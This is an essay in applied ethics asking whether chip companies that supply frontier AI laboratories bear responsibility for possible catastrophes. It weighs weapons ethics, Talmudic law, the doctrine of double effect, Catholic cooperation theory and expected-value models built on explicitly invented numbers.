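Weapons designers don't usually inflict the harm themselves, but Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) connects them to it through the means principle, under which it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. He thinks a weapons designer can never be confident of meeting that condition, because a design outlasts the emergency that prompted it. Leo Szilard, for example, pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that the Nazis would build one. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no such program, but the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

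Forge, a philosopher who would ban all weapons research, does not think that everyone who supplies weapons does wrong. He thinks the Soviet factories that provided T-34 tanks to fight the Germans were entirely justified, although the Soviet Union later used tanks of the same design to put down uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. Unlike a designer, who has to answer for wars that have not started, a supplier can see which war is going on and who is fighting it.

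Galliott objects that Forge's argument would also rule out designing cars. Cars kill people too, he says, and we regulate their design without forbidding anyone to design new ones. Forge replies that if a terrorist uses a Mack truck to kill people, we do not hold the truck's designer responsible, because the truck's primary purpose is to haul heavy goods.

The truck comparison helps Huang, and it works for many misuses of GPUs. If a criminal uses a gaming card to guess passwords, the card's designers are in much the same position as the truck's. But training models is one of the main things Nvidia designs its data-center accelerators to do, as hauling is for a truck. On Forge's scheme, frontier training is therefore part of their primary purpose, not a fortuitous use like the flower in the rifle.

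But the catastrophe critics fear is not part of that purpose. The nearest comparison may be a truck designed to carry unstable explosives. Its designer does not intend an explosion, so he is not a weapons designer, but he can't call carrying explosives an unforeseeable misuse of the truck. Whether he has done wrong depends on how likely an explosion is, what precautions people take and how badly anyone needs the explosives. Judging frontier training would require answering the same questions.

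### What Forge asks of people who don't make weapons

In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, Forge argues that people are responsible for what they foresee as well as for what they intend. He gives the example of a scientist who works on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. She intends only to make new fuel rods and dispose of dangerous waste, but she knows that the same methods yield material for bombs, so Forge holds her responsible for that use too. (The doctrine of double effect treats foreseen and intended effects differently, under certain conditions.) In Forge's view, scientists must avoid research that can have harmful outcomes unless they can justify it, while research that prevents harm should be encouraged but not required.

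Forge argues that a good use can offset a bad one only if it prevents harm, as waste disposal does. A merely neutral use cannot. He was writing about research projects, but applying his standard to chips would drastically shorten Huang's list. It would still include drug discovery, which prevents harm, but would exclude the 300 million people on Nvidia's gaming platform and most of the office workers who use AI to draft letters.

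This seems too strict. Roads would be safer if nobody drove to the beach, but most people think trips to the beach count for something when a society decides how much traffic to accept. The weaker claim that preventing harm counts for more than entertainment is more plausible. Even then, counting users wouldn't be enough to judge how much risk is justified, since a billion people enjoying themselves might justify less risk than a much smaller number whose lives depend on the product.

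Forge's account also leaves out some harms that critics of AI fear. He equates the bad use of a dual-use item with developing weapons, and grants that other harms could be added, though he thinks they would be more controversial. His account would cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, but not obviously one that escaped human control, because nobody would have set out to make a weapon.

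Forge also gives a practical reason for treating common goods leniently. In his note on the definition of dual use, he observes that Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. But he thinks it is pointless to classify goods as dual use if they are readily available and have many uses, since nobody can control their supply. This argument would exempt gaming cards but not a cluster of data-center chips that only a few companies can provide.

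### What the contrast gives chip sellers

The contrast with weapons still gives chip sellers a good deal:

- Harm is not what the product is for. An engineer who makes a GPU faster is not making it better at hurting people, whereas an engineer who makes a warhead more lethal is doing just that.
- Normal use hurts nobody. A seller who knows only that the customer will use the chip as intended has no reason to expect an injury.
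- The product can succeed without any harm. An arms company may do well out of a war, but Nvidia would have just as good a business if no AI model ever injured anyone.

The first point matters most because it concerns what the sellers are trying to do. The second is weaker when the worry is about a rare disaster, since a badly run chemical plant also hurts nobody on most days. The third shows that chip companies gain nothing from a catastrophe, but they still profit from the training runs that might cause one, and they earn the same whether or not the laboratory takes adequate care.

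### Weapons that protect people

Few weapons have only bad uses, however, which also weakens the contrast with chips. The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud forbade selling weapons to gentiles, whom they suspected of bloodshed, and even sharpening weapons for them. But they disagreed about shields. Some opposed selling them because soldiers who run out of weapons kill with their shields, while others replied that such soldiers run away. In Sefaria's *Avodah Zarah 16a*, Rav Nahman reports a ruling in favor of selling shields, which later codes adopted, according to My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 16*. Whether a sale was wrong could also depend on the buyer. When the rabbis asked why Jews of their own day sold weapons despite the ban, Rav Ashi answered that they sold them to the Persians, "who protect us." The medieval commentator Meiri, in a passage translated in the Freehof Institute's *Halakhah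 and Firearms Part One*, explained that people who rely on someone's protection ought to help him.

Forge replies that protection is only a derivative purpose of weapons, since a rifle deters because it can kill. He also denies that any weapon is inherently defensive, since an aggressor can use a missile shield to protect himself from retaliation. The United States kept cruise missiles to deter the Warsaw Pact, and after the Cold War it rearmed them and used them in the Gulf Wars. This is a strong argument against designers who say that their weapons will only defend people. But if the same missile can deter one war and then fight another, its morality depends on who has it and why, which is what people say about mixed-use goods.

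One remaining difference is that the good uses of a rifle depend on its power to injure, while the good uses of a GPU don't depend on its power to do harm. A rifle that could not wound anyone would be useless to the police as well as to murderers. Gaming cards would serve gamers just as well if they could not contribute to frontier training.

Killing is one of the intended uses of weapons, but Galliott says this has little moral relevance in the larger picture. He thinks designers should build weapons that, for instance, recognize the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike. If he is right, Forge judges arms makers too harshly. But chip sellers could then get little credit for their product's peaceful purpose, because they too would be judged by the good and harm people do with what they sell.

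### Innocent goods and guilty sales

A buyer may also want a mixed-use product for harm, like the man who bought a kitchen knife after saying he would murder his brother. The rabbis faced this problem with iron. Rav Adda bar Ahava forbade selling blocks of iron to gentiles because they would forge weapons from them. One objection was that hoes and axes contain iron too. Rav Zevid replied that the ban applied only to Indian iron, a superior grade that smiths used only for weapons. Whether the most advanced AI chips have become such a grade is a factual question, and the answer may change from one generation to the next.

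The discussion of shields includes an early version of Huang's remark about electricity. If selling shields is wrong because they protect soldiers in wartime, someone asks, why is selling wheat and barley allowed? The reply is that selling grain would also be wrong if Jews could refuse without making enemies. On this view, grain does help an army, but the seller is excused because refusing would do too much harm. The same excuse covers a power company that would have to black out a city to stop one criminal. It is much weaker for a chip company that can refuse one laboratory and keep supplying everyone else.

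The rabbis also considered buyers who do not want to hurt anyone. Rav Dimi bar Abba said that one may not sell weapons to a bandit, and the Talmud applies this even to a bandit who steals without killing, since he might kill to save himself when caught. Another rule forbids selling gentiles bears, lions or anything else that can injure the public. So a seller can't always excuse himself by pointing out that his customer doesn't want to hurt anyone. Critics accuse frontier laboratories of recklessness, and these cases are closer to that complaint than the plowing cow is. But a GPU, unlike a lion, isn't dangerous by itself. The chip seller is more like a butcher who supplies meat to someone raising lions in a crowded street, and he is to blame only if the keeper is doing wrong and he has reason to know it.

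Selling through someone else did not necessarily excuse the seller. Rabba, a Babylonian rabbi, sold a donkey to a Jew suspected of reselling livestock to gentiles, which the rabbis had forbidden. He argued that the man could just as easily resell it to another Jew. His colleague Abaye convinced him that this was no excuse, and Rabba is said to have chased the buyer for three parasangs, perhaps ten miles, to cancel the sale, without catching him.

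People who call chip companies arms dealers may mean that selling chips is wrong in itself, because chips are tools for causing harm. The difference between chips and weapons seriously weakens that charge. Forge argues against weapons because their primary purpose is to harm, which is not the purpose of a GPU. Under Aquinas's rule, the charge would fail even against people who make swords.

But many people who condemn arms dealers do not object to every arms sale. They may accept a company that equips a country defending itself against invasion, but condemn a dealer who sells the same rifles to a warlord. They object to the buyer, and that objection can also apply to a chip company. Amodei mentioned both nuclear weapons and North Korea in his comparison, so he was objecting to both the product and the buyer. Huang answered only the objection to the product.

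The difference between chips and weapons affects how suspicious a seller has to be. A rifle seller needs a reason to trust each buyer before a sale, while a chip seller may trust buyers until there is evidence against them.

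## Does the doctrine of double effect excuse the seller?

A chip company with good evidence that a customer's project is dangerous can no longer say that it assumed the best of a stranger, but it may still say that it only wants to sell chips and would be horrified if they contributed to a disaster. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to work out when such a plea succeeds. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose.

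### From self-defense to four conditions

Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Aquinas, who believed that only public authorities may intend to kill and so had to explain how a private citizen could lawfully kill an attacker. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, another article of the *Summa Theologiae*, he answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, not to kill the attacker. But he may not use more force than he needs, because even a well-meant act becomes unlawful if it is out of proportion to its end.

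Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas meant what later theologians took him to mean. In 1937 Vicente Alonso argued that Aquinas allowed the defender to choose killing as a means, as long as he did not want it for its own sake. The Jesuit Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), rejects that reading and gives what became a classic wording of the doctrine. A person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four things are true:

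1. The action itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. The first may attack a military target if it is important enough, although he foresees the deaths. The second may not kill civilians to break the enemy's morale, because he intends their deaths as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also quotes a Catholic version that requires anyone who could achieve the good effect without the bad one to do so. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, thinks people who cause such side effects must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm.

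### One sale of chips

Imagine that a company sells 20,000 accelerators to a frontier laboratory, which has said that it will use them to train its next model. Assume that the critics are right and that training the model creates a small but unreasonable risk of catastrophe. (If they are wrong, there is little for the doctrine to excuse.)

Selling computer equipment is morally indifferent in itself, much like making swords in Aquinas's view. A critic could describe the same act as supplying a reckless project, but the critic would then be assuming the verdict that the other conditions are supposed to help us reach. A catastrophe also isn't the means to any of the sale's good effects. The laboratory pays the company for chips, and a model can help people find drugs or check code without hurting anyone.

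In her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, Suzanne Uniacke tests whether someone intends an effect by asking whether their plan would still succeed without it. She imagines that her car's brakes fail on a hill and she swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, foreseeing that she will hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the curb. Her plan would still succeed if she unexpectedly missed him, so she does not intend to hit him. But a pilot who bombs civilians to break morale does intend to kill them, because his plan fails if they all survive.

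The chip seller passes this test. If the laboratory trains its model and no catastrophe follows, the seller still has its money and may sell to the laboratory again.

But if selling rifles is not wrong in itself, an arms dealer who only wants payment can meet the same three conditions as the chip company. Suppose he sells rifles to a warlord who has announced that he will massacre a village. The dealer doesn't intend the deaths, since he would keep his money even if the villagers escaped. The deaths aren't the means to his profit either, since the warlord pays on delivery. Yet hardly anyone thinks this sale is permissible.

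Melissa Moschella defends the doctrine but accepts a similar result in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2023). She compares two men who each burn down a house. One does it for money, knowing that someone inside will die. The other was hired to kill the person inside and gets nothing if the victim survives. Only the second man intends a death, but Moschella thinks they are equally culpable. She holds that callous disregard for a side effect can be as bad as intending harm, or worse.

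The intention condition therefore can't distinguish the chip seller from the arms dealer. If one sale is permissible and the other is not, the difference must be in how good each seller's reason is and what each has done to avoid the harm. The dealer's profit does not justify helping with a massacre. The chip company can argue that a catastrophe is much less likely than the massacre was, and that the laboratory's model may do a great deal of good.

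Moschella thinks that calculating expected benefits and harms is usually the wrong way to judge proportion. She asks instead whether it is fair to make other people bear the side effect. Bombing a small, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city would be unfair to the residents, even if nobody intended their deaths. She suggests that the attackers ask whether they would still bomb it if their own captured soldiers were next door. A chip executive could ask whether she would accept the risk if a rival made the sale and her company earned nothing. This is a useful check on self-interest, but it can't establish how large the risk is. Huang dismisses fears of catastrophe, so he would presumably accept the risk even if a rival made the sale.

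The good that justifies a side effect must also come from the act being judged. Uniacke's driver may count the children she saves by swerving, but not the people she has driven to the hospital in the same car. Gamers' pleasure is an effect of making GPUs in general, not of selling 20,000 accelerators to a laboratory, so whether it counts depends on which act we are judging.

The seller must also try to avoid the harm. Uniacke says that the driver should sound her horn if she can. Similarly, a chip company might ask how the laboratory tests its models, or write safety conditions into the contract. In the article after the one on self-defense, Aquinas holds that a man who accidentally kills someone while doing something lawful is innocent if he took due care, but not if he didn't, so a lawful trade is not a complete excuse. A sale that met every condition would be permissible, but that doesn't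 mean the company ought to make it.

### When somebody else does the harm

The philosopher Adam Briggle, in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, suggests that the doctrine can make sense of dual-use problems, because they involve pursuing a good effect while foreseeing a bad one. Uniacke agrees that the structure is similar but does not think these are standard cases. In a standard case, the agent is certain or nearly certain that the harm will follow and causes it directly, as the driver does. A scientist who publishes risky work often cannot tell how likely misuse is, and it happens only if somebody else chooses it.

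A chip sale is unusual for the same reasons. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the danger of a training run, and any harm would depend on what the laboratory decides to do after the sale.

Uniacke sees no reason in principle the doctrine should not cover harms that depend on another person's choice. In one of her examples, somebody jostles a pedestrian into the path of her swerving car. In another, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless she reveals where a Jewish family is hiding, and she refuses. She also imagines taking a job as a bartender. However careful she is, she will almost certainly someday serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody.

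She thinks the bartender's position is probably closest to a dual-use dilemma. The harm is indirect and depends on the customer, but the bartender poured the drink. By contrast, refusing to betray the family does not give the Gestapo the means to torture anyone.

The comparison with a bartender helps chip companies up to a point. Most of her customers get home safely, and few people think her job is wrong. But due care includes refusing another drink to a drunk man holding his car keys. She could not defend serving him by pointing out that everyone else at the bar was sober.

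Uniacke concludes that a person is responsible for harm that someone else does if two things are true:

- She can reasonably foresee that the other person will bring it about.
- Her own act gives that person the means or the opportunity.

Responsibility in this sense means that she must take the harm into account before acting and be ready to justify herself afterward. It is not the same as guilt, but she deserves some blame if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. Uniacke offers these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, which leaves open whether people may also have to answer for harms they merely fail to prevent.

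A chip supplier provides the means, but what it foresees is harder to establish. Nobody can reasonably foresee that a particular training run *will* cause a catastrophe. If the critics are right, though, the supplier can foresee that the laboratory will take an unreasonable risk with other people's lives, which is wrong even if no catastrophe follows. The supplier would then be responsible for helping the laboratory take that risk, which is serious, but not the same as helping with a massacre.

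On a broad reading of Uniacke's conditions, a power company would also have to answer for what criminals do with its electricity. This is less absurd than Huang implied, because the company can reasonably reply that it does not know who the criminals are.

The same reasoning underlies Uniacke's claim that supplying the means of a harm strengthens one's duty to prevent it. A caterer at a frontier laboratory who overhears that it is skipping safety tests may have some duty to tell someone. A company that sold the laboratory its chips would have a stronger duty to act, even if the sale had been reasonable. Uniacke also recognizes a strong but not absolute obligation not to give others the means of doing harm in the first place.

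### Formal and material cooperation

Uniacke's conditions do not distinguish between large and small contributions. Catholic theologians have a more detailed scheme for judging people who help others do wrong, in which formal cooperation is always wrong. In the encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in*, Klueg explains that cooperation is formal when the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The helper may want the wrong to happen, or may give help that has no purpose except to make it possible, such as fetching and setting up a ladder for a burglar.

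Cooperation is material when the helper does not share the wrongdoer's purpose and his help could serve some other end. Klueg's example is a shopkeeper who sells whiskey to a man who gets drunk on it. The shopkeeper does not necessarily want his customers drunk, and people buy whiskey for other reasons. Material cooperation may be permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself, his intention is good, and he has a proportionately grave reason, which are essentially the conditions of double effect.

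A product's innocent uses do not by themselves excuse the supplier, though the whiskey example sounds like the general-purpose defense. Most people who own a ladder use it to paint a ceiling or clean the gutters, but setting one up under a window for a burglar is still formal cooperation, because in those circumstances it can only help him break in. The same reasoning defeats the arms dealer's claim that he only wanted payment. If the warlord ordered the rifles for the massacre, supplying them can only serve that purpose, even if most rifles never kill anyone.

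Chips that a laboratory will use for both training and inference are more like the whiskey. A cluster that it orders solely for its next training run is closer to the ladder, if the run is wrong. The work of engineers who spend months making the laboratory's training software faster is also closer to the ladder. They may sincerely worry about the result, but they would find it hard to say they had no part in the plan.

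The scheme can apply even to a laboratory that means well and has no evil purpose for its supplier to share. The theologian and lawyer Cathleen Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, notes that when the manuals of moral theology call an act sinful, they mean that it is objectively wrong. The person's guilt also depends on what he knew and how free he was. A laboratory that sincerely believed its training was safe could therefore still be doing wrong, and its supplier could be cooperating in that wrong.

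Cooperation also comes in degrees. It is immediate when the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, and mediate when he contributes something else to it. Mediate cooperation is proximate if the contribution is closely connected to the wrong, and remote if it is not. In Klueg's example of an operation that the Church considers sinful, the anesthetist's help is proximate, while that of a nurse who prepares the instruments is remote. Kaveny measures the distance between the help and the wrong in time, space and the chain of causes. A helper whose contribution is closer to the wrong needs a better reason for making it.

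A company that sells chips is a mediate cooperator, because it doesn't train the model. Like the nurse, it finishes its work before the training run begins, though its chips do far more during the run than a tray of instruments does during surgery. A cloud company is closer to the anesthetist, because its own machines perform the training, often for months, and it can stop them at any time. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, is further from the laboratory than Nvidia.

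Kaveny adds that help is harder to justify if the wrongdoer could not succeed without it. Klueg likewise says that help is easier to justify if others would readily supply it. This gives some weight to the excuse that a competitor would make the sale anyway, but it does not by itself justify the sale. The excuse is weaker when chips are scarce and a canceled order is hard to replace.

It also matters how much the helper would lose by refusing. According to Klueg, nobody has to prevent another person's wrongdoing if doing so would seriously inconvenience him. But the Church set limits to this. In 1679 it condemned a list of lax moral opinions. One of them, which appears in *Source of Catholic Dogma 1200-1300*, was that a servant who knowingly helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman, by carrying a ladder or lending his shoulders, commits no mortal sin if he is afraid of, say,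 being thrown out of the house. A chip company that turned away one laboratory in a shortage would lose less than the servant, because it could sell to the next customer. But the servant knew what his master was about to do, whereas the catastrophe may never happen.

*War and Murder*, by the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1961), calls the distinction between intended and foreseen effects essential to Christian ethics, but complains of "double-think about double effect." Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* quotes a passage in which she describes this abuse of the doctrine as "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. Her example is the servant with the ladder, who means only to keep his job. A supplier who helps plan a training run and then says that he only sells chips is abusing the doctrine in the same way.

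### Where does intention stop?

The case of the servant raises the closeness problem. Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the exit, with dynamite as their only way out. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote her suggestion that the explorers might deny wanting to kill him and say they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces." The excuse is ridiculous, but it is hard to say how close an effect must be to a person's aim before he counts as intending it.

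Warren Quinn, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement. The explorers do that to the man in the exit, whether or not they intend his death. Moschella keeps a narrow account of intention and relies on fairness. She thinks someone who pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others may not intend the man's death, but wrongs him by forcing him to serve as a barrier.

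The closeness problem does not make a catastrophe part of what a chip seller intends, because a catastrophe is far removed from the sale and the seller's plan does not involve the possible victims. But if the training run itself is the wrong, it is harder to separate from the sale. A seller might say that it only wanted the laboratory to have the chips and would not have minded if they had stayed in their boxes, but that is uncomfortably like the explorers' excuse. A supplier that has also invested in the laboratory can hardly claim even this much, because its investment depends on the laboratory training models that people want to use.

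The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who already condemns frontier laboratories may therefore be too quick to say that their suppliers intend the danger.

### Does intention affect what a seller may do?

Other philosophers doubt that intentions affect whether an act is permissible at all. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, says that most moral philosophers thought they did until about forty years earlier.

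In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon adapts an example from Judith Thomson. A commander asks the prime minister whether it is permissible to bomb a munitions factory. The raid would kill some civilians, and their deaths might also weaken support for the war. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander would intend the deaths. For Scanlon, the answer depends on whether the military benefit justifies an exception to the rule against killing. The commander's intentions matter when we later assess how he made his decision.

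Thomson gives the example of a doctor who hates her dying patient and is delighted that the only drug that will relieve his pain will also kill him. The doctor is a bad person, but the patient should not have to wait for a kinder one.

Suppose two companies sell identical chips to the same laboratory on the same terms. The head of one wants money, and the head of the other secretly hopes that AI will wipe out humanity. The second is a monster, but if the sales really are alike in every other way, it seems strange to say that only one is permissible. (In practice they might not stay alike, since somebody who hoped for a disaster would be unlikely to report warning signs.)

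Defenders of the doctrine have replied to its critics. FitzPatrick (2003) argues in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* that critics have misunderstood how intention enters the doctrine. He distinguishes types of act from particular acts so that permissibility does not depend on an agent's character. Moschella objects that Scanlon's rules of war already allow attacks on military targets but not attacks on civilians meant to break morale. Scanlon needs to explain this difference without mentioning intention, and she thinks he has not.

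Moschella is right that the rule about civilians needs an explanation. But this dispute matters less for the chip seller than for the bombers, because critics generally accuse chip companies of helping to create a risk of catastrophe, not of wanting one.

Someone who rejects the doctrine can no longer treat a seller's innocent intention as part of what makes a sale permissible, but the seller still needs a good enough reason for exposing people to the risk and must still take due care. Uniacke's two conditions also still apply, and she herself asks whether the doctrine is needed to reach them. Critics mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy go further and argue that principles about when people may cause a particular kind of harm determine what is permissible without the doctrine. Briggle prefers risk assessment to double effect for practical policy.

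Intention can still affect how much blame a seller deserves. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends Scanlon's view that an act's permissibility, its meaning and the blame for it are separate questions. If so, a company that carefully investigated a laboratory and misjudged it perhaps should not have sold to it, but would deserve less blame than one that knew the laboratory was reckless and sold to it for the money.

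## Can many harmless uses outweigh a small chance of catastrophe?

A chip company might try to justify exposing people to a small chance of disaster by arguing that the combined benefits of games, drug research and ordinary office work outweigh it. The usual way to weigh likely benefits against an unlikely harm is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

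### Douglas's procedure

Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, applies this method to research that other people could misuse. His procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each course of action.
2. Work out the states of the world that could result, each of which is some combination of those outcomes.
3. Estimate the value and the probability of each state.
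4. For each course of action, multiply the value of each state by its probability and add up the results.
5. Choose the course of action with the highest total.

Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to look for a way to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The research has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The possible outcomes are then the vaccine alone (47.5% chance, +5,000 lives), the attack alone (2.5%, −100,000), both (2.5%, −95,000) and neither (47.5%, 0). Weighted by probability, these add up to 2,375 − 2,500 − 2,375 + 0 = −2,500, an expected net loss of 2,500 lives. Douglas assumes that nobody else would do the research, so abstaining has a value of 0 and, under the procedure, the scientist should abstain.

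The research in this example fails the test even though the good result is ten times as likely as the bad one, because the bad result is twenty times as large.

A count of uses leaves out the stakes in the same way. Seumas Miller, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, says that a baseball bat is dual-use only in a trivial sense, because serious dual-use problems involve harm on a very large scale. Suppose people misuse one bat in a thousand and one vial of deadly flu in a thousand. The proportions are the same, but nobody would sell the two on the same terms. A seller who knows that 99.9% of a product's uses are harmless still doesn't know whether the other 0.1% could do more harm than the rest do good.

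### Three options for the seller

To apply the procedure to chips, let G be the total value of the benign uses and g the benefit of the risky use, which the critics take to be frontier training. Let p be the chance of catastrophe that the risky use adds, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens, so the expected harm is pL. The table uses the invented values G = 900, g = 100, p = 0.001 and L = 200,000, which make pL 200.

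| What the seller does | Expected value | With the invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to everyone | G + g − pL | 900 + 100 − 200 = 800 |
| Refuses only the risky use | G | 900 |
| Sells to nobody | 0 | 0 |

Selling to everyone is much better than selling to nobody, because the benign uses more than make up for the net expected harm of the risky one. But refusing only the risky use is better still. Selling to everyone yields G + g − pL and refusing the risky use yields G, so the difference is g − pL. G cancels because the gamers and hospitals get their chips either way. Supplying the risky use is worthwhile only if g is greater than pL, and here g is 100 less than pL.

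A bigger benign market would not change this. If G were 9,000, selling to everyone would be worth 8,900 and refusing the risky use would be worth 9,000, so refusing would still be better by 100.

If a company can turn away one laboratory without affecting its other customers, the general-purpose defense gives it no reason not to. In the comparison with bird flu research, the defense had seemed only weaker. The seller has a justification if g is greater than pL and lacks one if g is less, regardless of how many gamers it also supplies. When Huang puts the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, he is arguing about p, and if he is right, he doesn't need to appeal to the billion GPU owners.

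G is not always large enough to justify selling to everyone, even when the only alternative is a total ban. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* points out that people who value everyone equally will consider a global catastrophe especially bad, because it harms so many people. If L were 2,000,000, selling to everyone would be worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, so selling nothing would be better. Refusing only the risky use would still be worth 900.

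Critics of risky flu research have reasoned in much the same way. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that funders should judge such experiments by "their marginal benefits, compared to those of safer approaches." Benefits that safer research can provide do not justify the risk of these experiments. They thought scientists could improve vaccines and surveillance more safely, for instance by developing universal flu vaccines or studying single viral proteins instead of whole viruses.

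Debates about dual-use goods often leave out oversight, the option between allowing something and banning it. Smithson shows in Rappert and Selgelid's book how this distorts people's choices. Suppose a regulator can only allow some research or ban it, and a ban would prevent all misuse. A cautious regulator might ban the research unless the odds against misuse are at least 10 to 1. That makes sense only if the harm a ban does when nobody would have misused the research is at most a tenth of the harm it prevents when somebody would have. Many people want to be that cautious but also think that bans seriously damage science. These views are compatible if the regulator can also choose oversight. In one of Smithson's examples, the regulator allows research without oversight when the odds against misuse are better than 10 to 1, bans it when they are worse than 2 to 1, and oversees it in between.

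Douglas adds that in real cases somebody else might do the risky thing anyway, so we have to compare one gamble with another. Let r be the chance that the laboratory would get equivalent chips from a competitor. Refusing is then worth G + r(g − pL). If r is 0.75, that comes to 900 − 75 = 825, compared with 800 for selling, so the advantage of refusing falls from 100 to 25. The advantage disappears if the laboratory is certain to find another supplier, and selling could become the better choice if that supplier would make the training more dangerous.

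### When controls are blunt

Real controls make mistakes. They miss some of the risky use, and they delay or put off some innocent customers. Suppose that they stop a share e of the risky use and lose a share c of the benign value. The result is worth

(1 − c)G + (1 − e)(g − pL),

which is better than selling to everyone if

e(pL − g) > cG.

The left side is the net harm that the controls prevent, and the right side is the benign value that they destroy. With the invented numbers and e = 0.9, the left side is 90 and the right side is 900c, so the controls are worthwhile if they destroy less than 10% of the benign value. If they destroy 5%, the result is 855 − 10 = 845, which is better than the 800 from supplying everyone. If they destroy 20%, the result is 720 − 10 = 710, and the seller would do better to supply everyone.

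The size of the benign market now matters. If G were 9,000, the same controls would be worthwhile only if they sacrificed at most 1% of it. A total ban sets e and c both at 100%, so it is worthwhile only if pL − g is greater than G. Huang's appeal to a billion users is thus a good objection to controls that block many harmless uses. A rule requiring every buyer of a gaming card to prove their identity might well fail this test, while a check on orders of 20,000 accelerators might pass it easily. Whether companies can enforce such a check is a technical question.

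The formula assumes that risk falls in proportion to risky use, so that stopping 90% of frontier training removes 90% of the danger. The actual reduction could be smaller or larger. If a single remaining laboratory could cause a catastrophe, the controls might remove only half of the risk. They would then prevent 100 units of expected harm but give up 90 units of benefit from the training they stopped, so they would be worthwhile only if they also lost less than about 1.1% of the value of benign uses. If all the danger came from the largest training runs, and the controls stopped those, that limit would rise to about 12%.

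### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody has a reliable figure to replace the invented value of p. Biologists have struggled with the same problem, although they at least have records of laboratory accidents. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports two estimates that started from the same data. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a high-security laboratory causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per year of work. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu experiments, allowed for his own laboratory's extra precautions and concluded that it would happen once in 33 billion years. The US government then commissioned an independent study. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, that study put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, which is still a fifty-fold range.

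Suppose p in the chip example were equally uncertain, somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.005. Selling to everyone would be worth 980 at the bottom of the range and 0 at the top, while refusing the risky use would be worth 900 either way. The two options are equal when p is g/L, or 1 in 2,000, which lies inside the range. Smithson explains that in such cases the standard methods for handling imprecise probabilities give no reason to prefer either option. The seller then has to decide on other grounds, such as how much caution the stakes call for. G is still irrelevant to the comparison, because the uncertainty is about p.

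People's estimates also depend on how the possibilities are listed. A person who knows nothing about three greyhounds might give each a one-in-three chance of winning a race. If ties are counted separately, there are seven possible results, and the same person might give each a one-in-seven chance. When psychologists asked why a car might fail to start, people gave a cause a higher probability if the list named it than if it fell under a general heading for other problems. An expert estimating the chance of "an AI catastrophe" may therefore give a lower figure than one who considers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control separately. Smithson suggests asking some groups of experts the general question and others the specific ones, then treating the answers as lower and upper estimates. He also warns that experts are overconfident. The ranges they are 90% sure of contain the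 right answer less than half the time.

Douglas argues that, despite the uncertainty, we should make the best estimates we can and treat the result as an imperfect guide. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) adds that an explicit estimate is better than an implicit one, even when it is very uncertain, because other people can see it and dispute it. This seems right. A company that supplies a laboratory without estimating p is still acting as if pL were smaller than g.

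Douglas also considers the complaint that no single scale can measure everything that matters. It is hard to say how many hours of gaming are worth a life. But a seller that can refuse the risky use without refusing gamers doesn't have to make that comparison. It becomes unavoidable only when controls would take chips away from gamers.

### Risk aversion

Selgelid describes a bet on one roll of a die in which you pay $100,000 if it lands on six and win $20,001 if it lands on anything else. On average you would gain 83 cents, but many people would have a one-in-six chance of losing their house, and almost everyone would think it irrational to play. Someone rich enough to play thousands of times could reasonably rely on the average, but that is harder to do when one loss might be a catastrophe that makes further play impossible.

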